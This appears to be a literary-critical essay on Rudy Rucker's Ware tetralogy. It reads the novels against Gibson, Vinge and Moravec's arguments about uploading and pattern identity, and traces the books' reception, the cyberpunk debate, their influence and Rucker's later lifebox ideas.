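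The two novels also differ in who resists. The police do so in *Neuromancer* and fail, while in *Software* the resistance comes from Sta-Hi and the smaller robots, who don't want to be absorbed, and it more or less succeeds. Rucker gave Earth's governments a larger part in *Wetware*, published four years after *Neuromancer*. An Artificial Intelligence Law restricts large computers, and those still in use, called asimovs, have behaviour locks that make them follow the old priorities. The owner of a Louisville riverboat gets around the law because he is a friend of the mayor.

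### Moravec on copies and persons

Erythrina expects to be the same person in the network, while the Flatline is sure that it isn't Pauley. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, written for a symposium at Yale University, Moravec (1986) tried to settle by argument whether a copied mind is the same person. Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked, lists the paper as *Dualism from Reductionism*. Ralph Numbers had said four years earlier that only the pattern counts, though Moravec had already assumed this in his 1978 essay.

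Moravec now named the two sides. Body identity is the view that a person is the particular stuff of a human body. On this view, copying a mind and destroying the body kills someone and leaves an impostor. Moravec himself held the opposing view, pattern identity, which says that the person continues if the process in the head and body continues, and that "the rest is mere jelly".

He tests the two views on a matter transmitter, a machine that takes a traveller apart atom by atom and sends instructions for building a duplicate out of local atoms. If nobody has turned on the receiver, the traveller is plainly dead. A defender of body identity asks why turning it on should make any difference to the man in the transmitter. The problem is worse with two receivers, because two people step out with equal claims to be the traveller, and surely they can't both be him.

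Moravec answers that they can. He types the sentence "I am not jelly", and it appears in every copy of a book, but it is still one message, which survives until every copy is gone and everyone has forgotten it. He thinks a person is like that, except that a person is a process as well as a pattern, so two running copies soon have different experiences and become different people. Moravec thinks that nobody is lost if someone kills one copy at the instant of arrival, but that killing one after both have lived for a year is the murder of a unique human being. He can't say exactly when the change comes, and he compares the question to asking when a fetus becomes a person.

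Moravec's answer is consistent, but his comparison with a message assumes what he needs to prove. It can't matter to a printed sentence which copy somebody burns, because a sentence has no point of view. A traveller who steps out of one booth and sees a gun does have one, and the safety of his double in the other booth is not obviously a comfort. Moravec expects this reaction, and calls the fear of death in someone with a recent backup "an evolutionary hangover from your one-copy past". He may be right about where the fear comes from, but people would feel it whether or not pattern identity were true, so it is weak evidence for or against it.

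Cobb behaves just as Moravec would expect. When Sta-Hi's father, a policeman, holds a pistol to Cobb's neck, Cobb can blow up his robot body and wake in another by saying one word. He has changed bodies once before, yet he hesitates because he is "scared to die again". Then he says the word and finds himself at the wheel of the ice-cream truck. A few hours later he thinks that the "Cobbness" on Mr. Frostee's chips is the same as the Cobbness of the man, just as a right hand and a left hand have the same fiveness.

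Rucker and Moravec even reach the same strange conclusion. Cobb founds a religion on the idea that a possible mind is as good as an actual one, and he is preaching it by the end of *Software*. Moravec asks whether a person whose whole future is implicit in a mathematical description would need any hardware, or whether "mere mathematical existence" would feel the same from the inside, but he writes that he isn't prepared to take the idea further.

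But *Software* makes a joke of what Moravec promises after the transfer. Moravec's patient gets a shiny new body in a style, colour and material of his choice, and a mind that he can open up and improve, whereas Cobb gets the letter in his chest and a subroutine for sex that he has to call up with the title of an old rock and roll song. Rucker wrote this before Moravec's paper existed, so he was not parodying it, but he had thought about who would own and maintain the machine, which Moravec hardly mentions.

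### Slow transfers and mind children

Moravec offers several alternatives for people who dislike his surgery, including the one in *True Names*. He calls Vinge's method "particularly slow and gentle" because Erythrina replaces one ability at a time and stays herself throughout. In another, a portable computer, perhaps worn like eyeglasses, watches and listens to its owner for years until it can fool his friends on the telephone. When he dies, it moves into a mechanical body and takes over his life. The computer closely resembles the lifebox in Rucker's "Soft Death", from the same year, except that Moravec presents his version as a way to survive.

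Neither route fits Moravec's definition very well. A machine could predict everything a man will say without going through the process in his head. Erythrina wrote programs to do the work of her lost faculties without scanning her brain, and they work so well that she seems extraordinarily quick in the network. She has replaced parts of the old process with better ones. If she stays the same person only while the original process continues unbroken, her survival depends on how much of it is still running at any moment, and by the end none of it is.

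The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose saw a danger in any gradual transfer. Reviewing Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, he pointed out that a patient might well not notice the loss of a small piece of cortex. As the surgeon removes more, less of the patient is left to notice anything, and awareness could fade without the patient ever objecting. Penrose thinks consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, and a reader who disagrees has less reason to expect this outcome. Erythrina would be especially at risk because her mind is already fading.

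In *Mind Children*, Moravec turned his ideas into a history of the future. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) describes robots as "our artificial progeny". In his account, genes gave rise to brains, brains to culture and culture to machines, which will carry the culture on without the genes. He also recalculated the computing power needed to match a human brain. The human retina produces about a million results ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to estimate 10 trillion for the whole brain. In 1978 he had thought that a million dollars might buy a machine equal to a human being within ten years. Ten years later, he expected supercomputers to reach that level in a little over twenty years, and personal computers in forty.

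The surgery is gorier than it was in 1978. The robot's hand sinks through the brain layer by layer, and when it lifts out, the abandoned body "goes into spasms and dies". People undergo the surgery because they can't bear to be left behind, "staring stupidly" at machines that have to explain their discoveries in baby talk.

Moravec and Rucker both thought of robots as humanity's children. Moravec's humans chase after machines that would do well without them, while Rucker's machines keep coming back to humans, first for their minds and then for their bodies.

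### Wetware: robots in human bodies

Rucker wrote the first draft of *Wetware* (1988) in about six weeks in February and March 1986, as Moravec was presenting his paper. The opening chapter began as a short story. Gibson contributed a couple of pages to it, and Rucker based the look of the reclusive scientist Max Yukawa on him.

By 2030, humans have taken over the boppers' city on the Moon, and the boppers live underground nearby. The newest boppers think with light in optical fibres, so they no longer have to stay cold. One of them, Berenice, learned her English from Edgar Allan Poe's writing and works at the tanks where the boppers grow human organs. She and her sisters want to put bopper software on "all-meat bodies" and join the information network of life on Earth. A rival faction would rather leave Earth's information behind and build a far more powerful processor.

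Berenice's group plants an embryo in Della Taze, a young woman related by marriage to Cobb's daughter. According to the encyclopedia article *Wetware (novel)*, the group also frames her for murder so that she will flee to Earth. After a nine-day pregnancy, Della gives birth to Manchile, whose genes code for bopper software in his brain and sperm. He is the first of the meatbops, who are part human and part robot.

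Manchile complicates the first novel's division between hardware and software, because DNA is a program that builds the machine it runs on. His mind grows along with his body instead of being loaded in afterwards, and he can pass it on by fathering children. Copying Cobb's mind took a kind of surgery, whereas the meatbops copy theirs through ordinary inheritance.

The humans strike back with a mould that destroys computer chips, and by the end of 2031 the boppers are extinct. But the mould also grows through the soft plastic that the boppers wore as a skin, and the plastic begins to think. Rucker called the results moldies, and in The Fantasy Hive's *Interview with Rudy Rucker (WARE TETRALOGY)* (2021) he describes them as this plastic "with a nervous system that's based on fungi".

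### Freeware: minds that arrive as signals

In *Freeware* (1997), set in 2053, moldies live on Earth alongside humans, having become citizens in 2038 according to Rucker's timeline. Rucker made them flexible, slug-like and smelly because he wanted something as unlike the usual metal man as possible. The same mouldy plastic moves, feels and thinks, so a moldie's body is also its computer. It can still run somebody else's mind. Sta-Hi's wife, Wendy, is a personality in a plastic ruff worn around the neck of a human body, which Rucker's working notes call "just an accessory". Her situation is the reverse of Cobb's, because her mind runs in the plastic and controls a human body. She also shows how far Rucker's picture of computers had moved since 1980, when he needed a refrigerated truck to hold one mind.

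The freeware of the title is alien minds, which travel throughout the universe as compressed files in the form of radiation. When one of these signals hits an object that can do enough computing, the object may wake up as the alien. Moravec had also imagined sending minds to distant stars, but his traveller first has a robot built at the other end to receive him. Rucker's aliens take over whatever they hit, and on Earth that means the bodies of moldies who already have minds of their own. Being able to run anywhere helps the pattern that travels, but it may do great harm to whoever already occupies the body. The big boppers had to send a gang to steal minds one at a time, while the aliens can take over a body just by reaching it.

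### Realware: matter on demand

Thornton (2021) explains in *REALWARE by Rudy Rucker (BOOK REVIEW)* that the heroes destroy all of these aliens but Shimmer, who experiences time in two dimensions and can slip into a version of events in which she survives. In *Realware* (2000) she brings in five more of her kind, the Metamartians, and they give humanity the alla, a handheld device that rearranges matter according to the user's thoughts. Hunger, homelessness and most of the economy disappear overnight. People use the alla to make a great deal of art, as well as weapons.

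In *Software* a mind needed hardware that somebody else had built. The alla removes that last dependence because it can turn a description into the thing described, even a living being, so software can now produce hardware on demand. But humans, moldies and Metamartians come to agree that allas are a disaster for any species that lives in only one dimension of time, and at the end a crowd calls for the Metamartians' god, Om, to take all the allas away.

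By then Cobb has been brought back from storage and is running on a moldie. Rucker had modelled him on his own father, who had a scar from heart surgery and was terrified of dying. His father died in 1994, not long after a painful argument with Rucker. In the last scene, Cobb decides to leave Earth with the Metamartians. His grandson Willy offers to make another Cobb from the stored software to live on Earth in his place, but Cobb asks him not to, saying, "I don't want anyone bringing me back to Earth again."

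Cobb talks as though the new Cobb would be himself, as Moravec would say, and so he refuses. He would have no reason to mind a copy that was only an impostor. At the end of *Software* he asked about a spare copy of himself, but now he hopes to get into the SUN, where he expects to find heaven, and he would like to be allowed to finish.

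## What critics made of the novels and what they influenced

### Awards and reviews

*Software* won the first Philip K. Dick Award in 1983. Admirers of Dick had founded the award that year in memory of the novelist, who died in 1982. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Philip K Dick Award*, it goes to science fiction or fantasy first published in paperback, because much of Dick's best work had appeared that way, without fanfare. The judges were the writers Thomas M. Disch, Ursula K. Le Guin and Norman Spinrad. The other finalists, listed in the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Philip K. Dick Award 1983* (2012), included John Sladek's robot novel *Roderick* and J. M. Coetzee's *Waiting for the Barbarians*. Disch had already called Rucker's *White Light*, a novel about a mathematician's journey through infinity, "the most auspicious debut in the SF field" in longer than he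 could remember.

*Wetware* shared the 1989 Philip K. Dick Award with Paul J. McAuley's *Four Hundred Billion Stars*. *Freeware* did not win the award, although the critic John Clute says it did in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Rucker, Rudy*. The encyclopedia's own list of winners has Stepan Chapman's *The Troika* for *Freeware*'s year, and the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Rudy Rucker* records only two Dick nominations for Rucker, both of which won. *Freeware* was nominated for the Seiun, a Japanese award, as a translated novel.

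Small juries liked Rucker's work better than science fiction readers in general did. *Wetware* came seventeenth in the annual poll of the trade magazine *Locus*. In *Rudy Rucker interview*, a 2012 conversation for the website Boing Boing, Rucker told Brendan Byrne that he had written twenty-one science fiction novels without a nomination for a Hugo or a Nebula, the field's two best-known prizes. He suspected that most of his readers came from outside the usual science fiction audience.

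The British critic David Langford reviewed *Software* for the games magazine *White Dwarf* in December 1985. He discussed it again in the entry on uploading he and Brian Stableford wrote for *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. They call the attractions of a software heaven "obvious, if slightly dubious", and ask whether a copy of the information in a brain truly represents the person.

Newspaper reviewers mostly enjoyed the jokes and the many ideas. Rucker keeps extracts from reviews in a file on his website, *Reviews of Books by Rudy Rucker*, though he chose favorable ones. The *Denver Post* found in *Freeware* "a view of robots unlike anything Isaac Asimov ever considered". The *Washington Post Book World* thought the series might be among the most important in science fiction of the previous fifteen years. A reviewer for SciFi.com noted that *Realware* turns unexpectedly serious, even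 tragic. *Publishers Weekly* reviewed the omnibus of the four novels in August 2010 and found them "exuberantly fresh despite their age".

In Cyberartsweb's *That Miraculous Josephson Junction* (1998), a student on a university course about cyberspace complains that Rucker takes great care over neuroscience and computing but brings only "a neglectful naivete" to the mind and the soul. The student adds that even Gibson, who knew little about computers, handled these themes better. The complaint is reasonable about Cobb's sermon on existence, which nobody in the book is equipped to answer, but unfair to the scene in which Ralph Numbers melts in the sun and clings to his own consciousness even though he knows his friends have a backup. Rucker presents the problem with copies as clearly there as Gibson does anywhere.

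### The cyberpunk dispute

Rucker was one of the writers who called themselves cyberpunks. Dag describes a self-conscious movement whose members went to the same conventions, wrote forewords for one another and worked on joint projects. Rucker published stories with Bruce Sterling from 1985 and had a story in Sterling's *Mirrorshades* (1986), the movement's best-known anthology. In his essay collection *Seek!* (1999), quoted by Dag, Rucker says that he, Gibson, Sterling and John Shirley grew up "under the spell of beatnik literature" and somehow got the chance to start a movement of their own. The audience at a 1985 panel in Austin nearly shouted down Rucker, Shirley and Sterling. Rucker told Byrne that writers who make nobody angry aren't trying hard enough.

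It is harder to say whether his novels are cyberpunk. Clute argues in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction that any attempt to describe Rucker convincingly as a cyberpunk "must founder on a simple distinction". Cyberpunk writers describe life in a crowded, desolate near future with a virtual world attached, and neither they nor their characters much need to understand how that virtual world works. Rucker is interested in working that out. Clute traces this interest to Lewis Carroll's mathematical games, Edwin A. Abbott's *Flatland* (1884), whose characters are flat shapes, and Charles H. Hinton's writings on the fourth dimension, which Rucker edited. He sees little influence on Rucker from the crime films that inspired much cyberpunk.

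Much in the Ware novels supports Clute. Rucker stops the plot of *Software* so that a hologram of Gödel can explain why robots had to evolve, while Gibson never says how anyone made Wintermute. But Clute draws his main examples from *White Light* and other early novels about infinity and higher dimensions, which are more abstract than the Ware books. Sta-Hi doesn't understand much of what happens to him, and Rucker spends many pages on how it feels to be stoned, broke and hunted by people who want to eat your brain.

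In his 2007 talk, Rucker defined cyberpunk as "the web plus software immortality". He credited Gibson with the first part and himself with the second, admitting that he had not foreseen the Web when he wrote *Software*. The definition leaves out punks, and it helps Rucker less than he seems to think. By its terms, *Software* is only half a cyberpunk novel, while *Neuromancer* is a whole one because it has both a worldwide network and a recorded mind. *True Names*, published the year before *Software*, also meets the full definition.

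Weidenbaum looks for cyberpunk in the novel's treatment of the body. He thinks "soft" is the important half of the title *Software*, and that Rucker treats embodiment as "the essence of life", which Weidenbaum considers the opposite of a story about data outpacing human thought. He points to Cobb's first sight of his robot double, which has Cobb's face and surgical scar but looks healthier because it doesn't carry his worries. He also mentions Sta-Hi, who wants to sleep with a woman he knows is a machine and keeps thinking of the wires behind her eyes.

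Rucker cares about bodies, but he defends them less firmly. Cobb can lose one robot body and wake up in another, but he still needs to feel that he has a body, which is why the boppers had to write him a program for getting drunk.

Sterling's account of the movement, which Dag quotes from the preface to *Mirrorshades*, strengthens Weidenbaum's case. Sterling's two central themes were the invasion of the body, by prosthetic limbs, implants and genetic alteration, and the invasion of the mind, by artificial intelligence and machines wired to the brain. *Software* and *Wetware* contain nearly everything on his list, along with the drug users and drifters that critics expect of cyberpunk. Rucker could not have written *Software* to fit the label, because Bruce Bethke's story "Cyberpunk", which gave the movement its name, did not appear until 1983.

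The series came closest to cyberpunk with *Wetware* in 1988, and the later books moved away from it. A reviewer for The Fantasy Hive finds *Wetware* more explicitly cyberpunk than *Software*, which is probably right, since Rucker wrote it after *Neuromancer* and gave it a private detective. Dag quotes the critic Carlen Lavigne's rule that cyberpunk "features no aliens, very few foreign planets". The Moon setting might be allowed as an exception, but *Freeware* brings minds from other galaxies to Earth, and *Realware* adds a god.

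### What scholars have argued

Dag's main subject is transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. She reads Rucker alongside Gibson and George Alec Effinger, and argues that all three attack this hope. Cyberpunk writers, in her account, put machines that lengthen life and improve the body on the open market, in societies with weak governments and strong corporations. Anybody may use these machines in theory, but only the rich can afford to, and the powerful turn them against everyone else. The pursuit of a better kind of human being therefore leads to "widespread abuse, exploitation and degradation".

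*Software* supports the part about exploitation, since the big boppers have people killed for their minds and treat smaller robots as spare limbs. The part about money fits less well. Cobb is poor, and the boppers pay him to accept an operation that no rich man on Earth could buy. Afterwards, he has no control over the computer he runs on. In *Realware* everyone gets an alla, and the danger comes from giving so much power to so many people at once.

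Rucker also probably did not mean to attack the hope of software immortality itself. In the 2007 talk he listed it among the "dreams to beckon us forward", and he attributed some of the pleasures of the Web to the wish for it. His novels are hard on the people and machines who offer immortality, but fairly gentle with an old man who wants it because he is afraid.

In *There and Back Again*, Robert M. Geraci (2011) calls depictions of uploading in fiction and popular science "authentic fakes", meaning secular practices that serve a real religious function, in this case for transhumanists. He argues that science fiction turned against the promise of uploaded immortality in the 1980s, while popular science kept promoting it. In his account, novelists embraced the promise again in the twenty-first century, as in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) and Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic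 Kingdom* (2003). Geraci's references include Rucker's *Realware* and the one-volume edition of the first three Ware novels, but he bases his argument on Stross and Doctorow.

Rucker's novels would have been an interesting test of Geraci's summary of the decade. Cobb founds a religion on his own survival, which Rucker presents as a racket that may also be true. At the end of the series Cobb turns down another copy and goes looking for a traditional heaven, finally rejecting what the boppers offered him, as Geraci would expect. But Rucker never suggests that the copying fails, and by *Freeware* living people treat stored minds as a normal part of family life. *True Names* fits Geraci's chronology even less well, because Vinge lets Erythrina escape death on her own terms in 1981. These books show that the decade was more divided than Geraci describes.

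Dag complains that critics have "comparatively ignored" Rucker and Effinger beside Gibson. The early academic work on cyberpunk tends to support her. In *Postcards from the Posthuman Solar System*, Scott Bukatman (1991) described the body in recent science fiction and horror as "a site of exploration and transfiguration", a phrase that could also describe the meatbops. Yet in *Grunge Futurism*, a review of Bukatman's book *Terminal Identity*, Julian Loose (1993) named Gibson as the writer who received extensive tribute.

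Paul Matthews's *Supercedure* (2023), a chapter on how novelists imagine minds beyond the human, covers backup copies and uploading but does not mention Rucker. It discusses Gibson, Stross, Greg Egan and Dennis Taylor, whose hero Bob wakes as the program running a self-reproducing space probe and wonders whether his copies are still Bob. Matthews describes the theme as the separation of mind and body, "software and hardware", the same terms Cobb uses to think about his own case in Rucker's *Software* (1982).

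Critics haven't entirely neglected the novels. Brian McHale drew on them in *Constructing Postmodernism* (1992), and Damien Broderick took the title and subject of *Transrealist Fiction* (2000) from Rucker's term for turning one's own life into science fiction. Broderick was interested in that method, though, and only partly in robots.

### Evidence of influence

Gibson comes closest of any writer to saying that he took something from Rucker, which would be the best evidence of influence. He wrote the introduction to the 2010 omnibus, and according to a reader's note on the book site Hardcover, he discusses the role of *Software* as a "primum movens", or first mover, of cyberpunk. The paraphrase may be loose, because the same reader mistakenly says that Cobb goes to Mars rather than the Moon. Gibson was also a friend writing an introduction, so he may have been generous, and he could agree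 that the book came first without having borrowed from it. The only recorded contribution between the two writers is the couple of pages that Gibson supplied for *Wetware*, although Filthy Phil may look like an early version of the Dixie Flatline.

Doctorow plainly admires Rucker. In Doctorow's novel *Walkaway* (2017), a scientist called Dis dies after her colleagues have used her own research to copy her brain. Rucker reviewed the book, and in *Rudy Rucker on Walkaway* (2017), a post on his website Craphound, Doctorow called the review "a most welcome treat" and grouped it with the praise he had received from his literary heroes. Ten years earlier he had described Rucker's *Postsingular* as "a kick-ass, weird-ass post-cyberpunk novel". But he doesn't say in these remarks that Cobb influenced Dis, and by 2017 he could have found copied brains in dozens of books.

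Stross has called Rucker "the most consistently brilliant imagination working in SF today", and Gibson has proposed him as a national treasure. Both remarks appear in *Reviews of Books by Rudy Rucker* under *Mathematicians in Love* (2006), which is not part of the Ware series. They show that Rucker's colleagues read and admired him.

The other connections are only resemblances. In Stross's *Accelerando*, people become software and take apart much of the solar system to build computers large enough to run on. A passage that Matthews quotes describes them as having "migrated—while still awake—right out of our own heads". This is close to Moravec's patient, who chats with the surgeon throughout, and very little like Cobb, whose brain went through a slicer. Stross also uses the word "wetware", but it predates Rucker's novel, and Sterling had used it in *Schismatrix* (1985).

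Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) contains a closer parallel to the Ware novels. Its central character, Paul Durham, runs a computer copy of himself and calculates the copy's mental states out of order and on scattered machines, but the copy notices no difference. Durham concludes that a mind needs no computer to hold it together, because its pattern will assemble itself from random events anywhere in the universe, and he starts a simulated world that he expects to continue after the hardware stops. Cobb preached something like this in *Software* when he said that possible existence was as good as actual existence. But Moravec had wondered about "mere mathematical existence" in 1986, and Egan reaches his conclusion through a careful sequence of experiments that has no counterpart in Rucker. There is no evidence that Egan took the idea from either of them, and neither Egan nor Stross is known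 to have named the Ware novels as a source.

Langford and Stableford put *Software* in a line that runs from *True Names* through *Permutation City* to *Accelerando*, and say that uploading became "a virtual cliché" after Vinge. That line is a chronology. Resemblance between the novels is poor evidence of influence, because once an idea is that common, a novelist can pick it up without knowing who had it before.

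Rucker said in 2007 that his idea had served as "a metaphor, a guide, a vision", and that the thought of uploading ourselves had led to photo-sharing, personal web pages, social networks and blogs. He named no engineer or company that had got the idea from him, and people had plenty of other reasons to put their photographs online.

### Rucker, the singularity and the lifebox

According to io9's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, Rucker used to mock the singularity, until Stross's *Accelerando* persuaded him that there were good stories in it. Some science fiction writers had been saying that nobody could write about a future so strange. Rucker thought writing about such a future was exactly what science fiction was for, and Stross was already doing it. The organised conferences still irritated him, as did seeing Ray Kurzweil, whom he called "a middle-brow popularizer", turn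 the subject into a bestseller.

The result was *Postsingular* (2007), which opens with uploading as a catastrophe. Tiny self-reproducing machines called nants eat Mars and start on Earth, converting its living things into copies in a virtual world, until the inventor Ond Lutter stops them with a virus. Ond then releases a gentler kind, the orphids, which settle on every surface and connect everyone to a shared network. He does brilliant calculations with the network's help, but when he disconnects, he can't remember his thoughts because much of the thinking happened outside his head.

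Rucker did not want *Postsingular* to end in a digital paradise. He believed that most people who wrote about the singularity had it "absolutely wrong", and that computer chips would become obsolete, as the steam engine had. He argued that every natural object already performs very complex computations, and that people would need to find a way to talk to it. At the end of the novel, he unrolls a hidden eighth dimension to give every point on Earth infinite memory. In the sequel, *Hylozoic*, stones in a wall talk about how much they enjoy the view.

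Rucker had also lost some of his interest in living forever. An artery burst in his brain in 2008 and nearly killed him. Four years later he told Byrne, "You get the one lifetime and it's enough." He said that people obsessed with immortality were on an ego trip, and that those who promised it within thirty years, often while selling expensive vitamins, were running "a con". Although he had written about uploading in *Software*, he said he didn't expect it to happen any time soon.

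Rucker went on developing the lifebox, a more modest proposal. In *Saucer Wisdom* (1999), an old man dictates his memories to one, and after his death his grandchildren ask it rude questions about the girls he took out in his first car. The lifebox tells them they are too young and goes back to talking about the car. In *The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul* (2005), Rucker argued that the links between memories matter as much as the memories, because they preserve how a person jumps from one thought to the next. He expected the device to match words in a question to words in its records, not to reason. He later put a simple version on the Web that searches his own collected writings.

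Chatbots built on large language models changed what Rucker thought was possible. In the blog post where he claims to have predicted software immortality, he noted that by 2023 a lifebox no longer had to interview anybody. A neural network could learn from everything a person had written or said, and might then produce new remarks in the same manner. "And now it's all coming true," he wrote, which is hard to reconcile with what he had told Byrne unless "it" means the lifebox. In 2007 he had said that even an artificially intelligent copy of him online didn't seem like true immortality.

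Rucker still worried about who would own the machine. The post includes a scene from his novel *Juicy Ghosts* (2021), in which a dead woman named Mary wakes in a lifebox on a company's servers. Storage is free for the first year. After that, residents pay rent or do odd jobs for the company, under a licence agreement a hundred million words long that none of them has read.

In most of the post, however, Rucker argues that he deserves recognition. He quotes at length from forty years of his own books and ends, "So give me some credit." Ted Wade, who writes about building replicas of personalities, replied in the comments that he had given Rucker credit in 2019.
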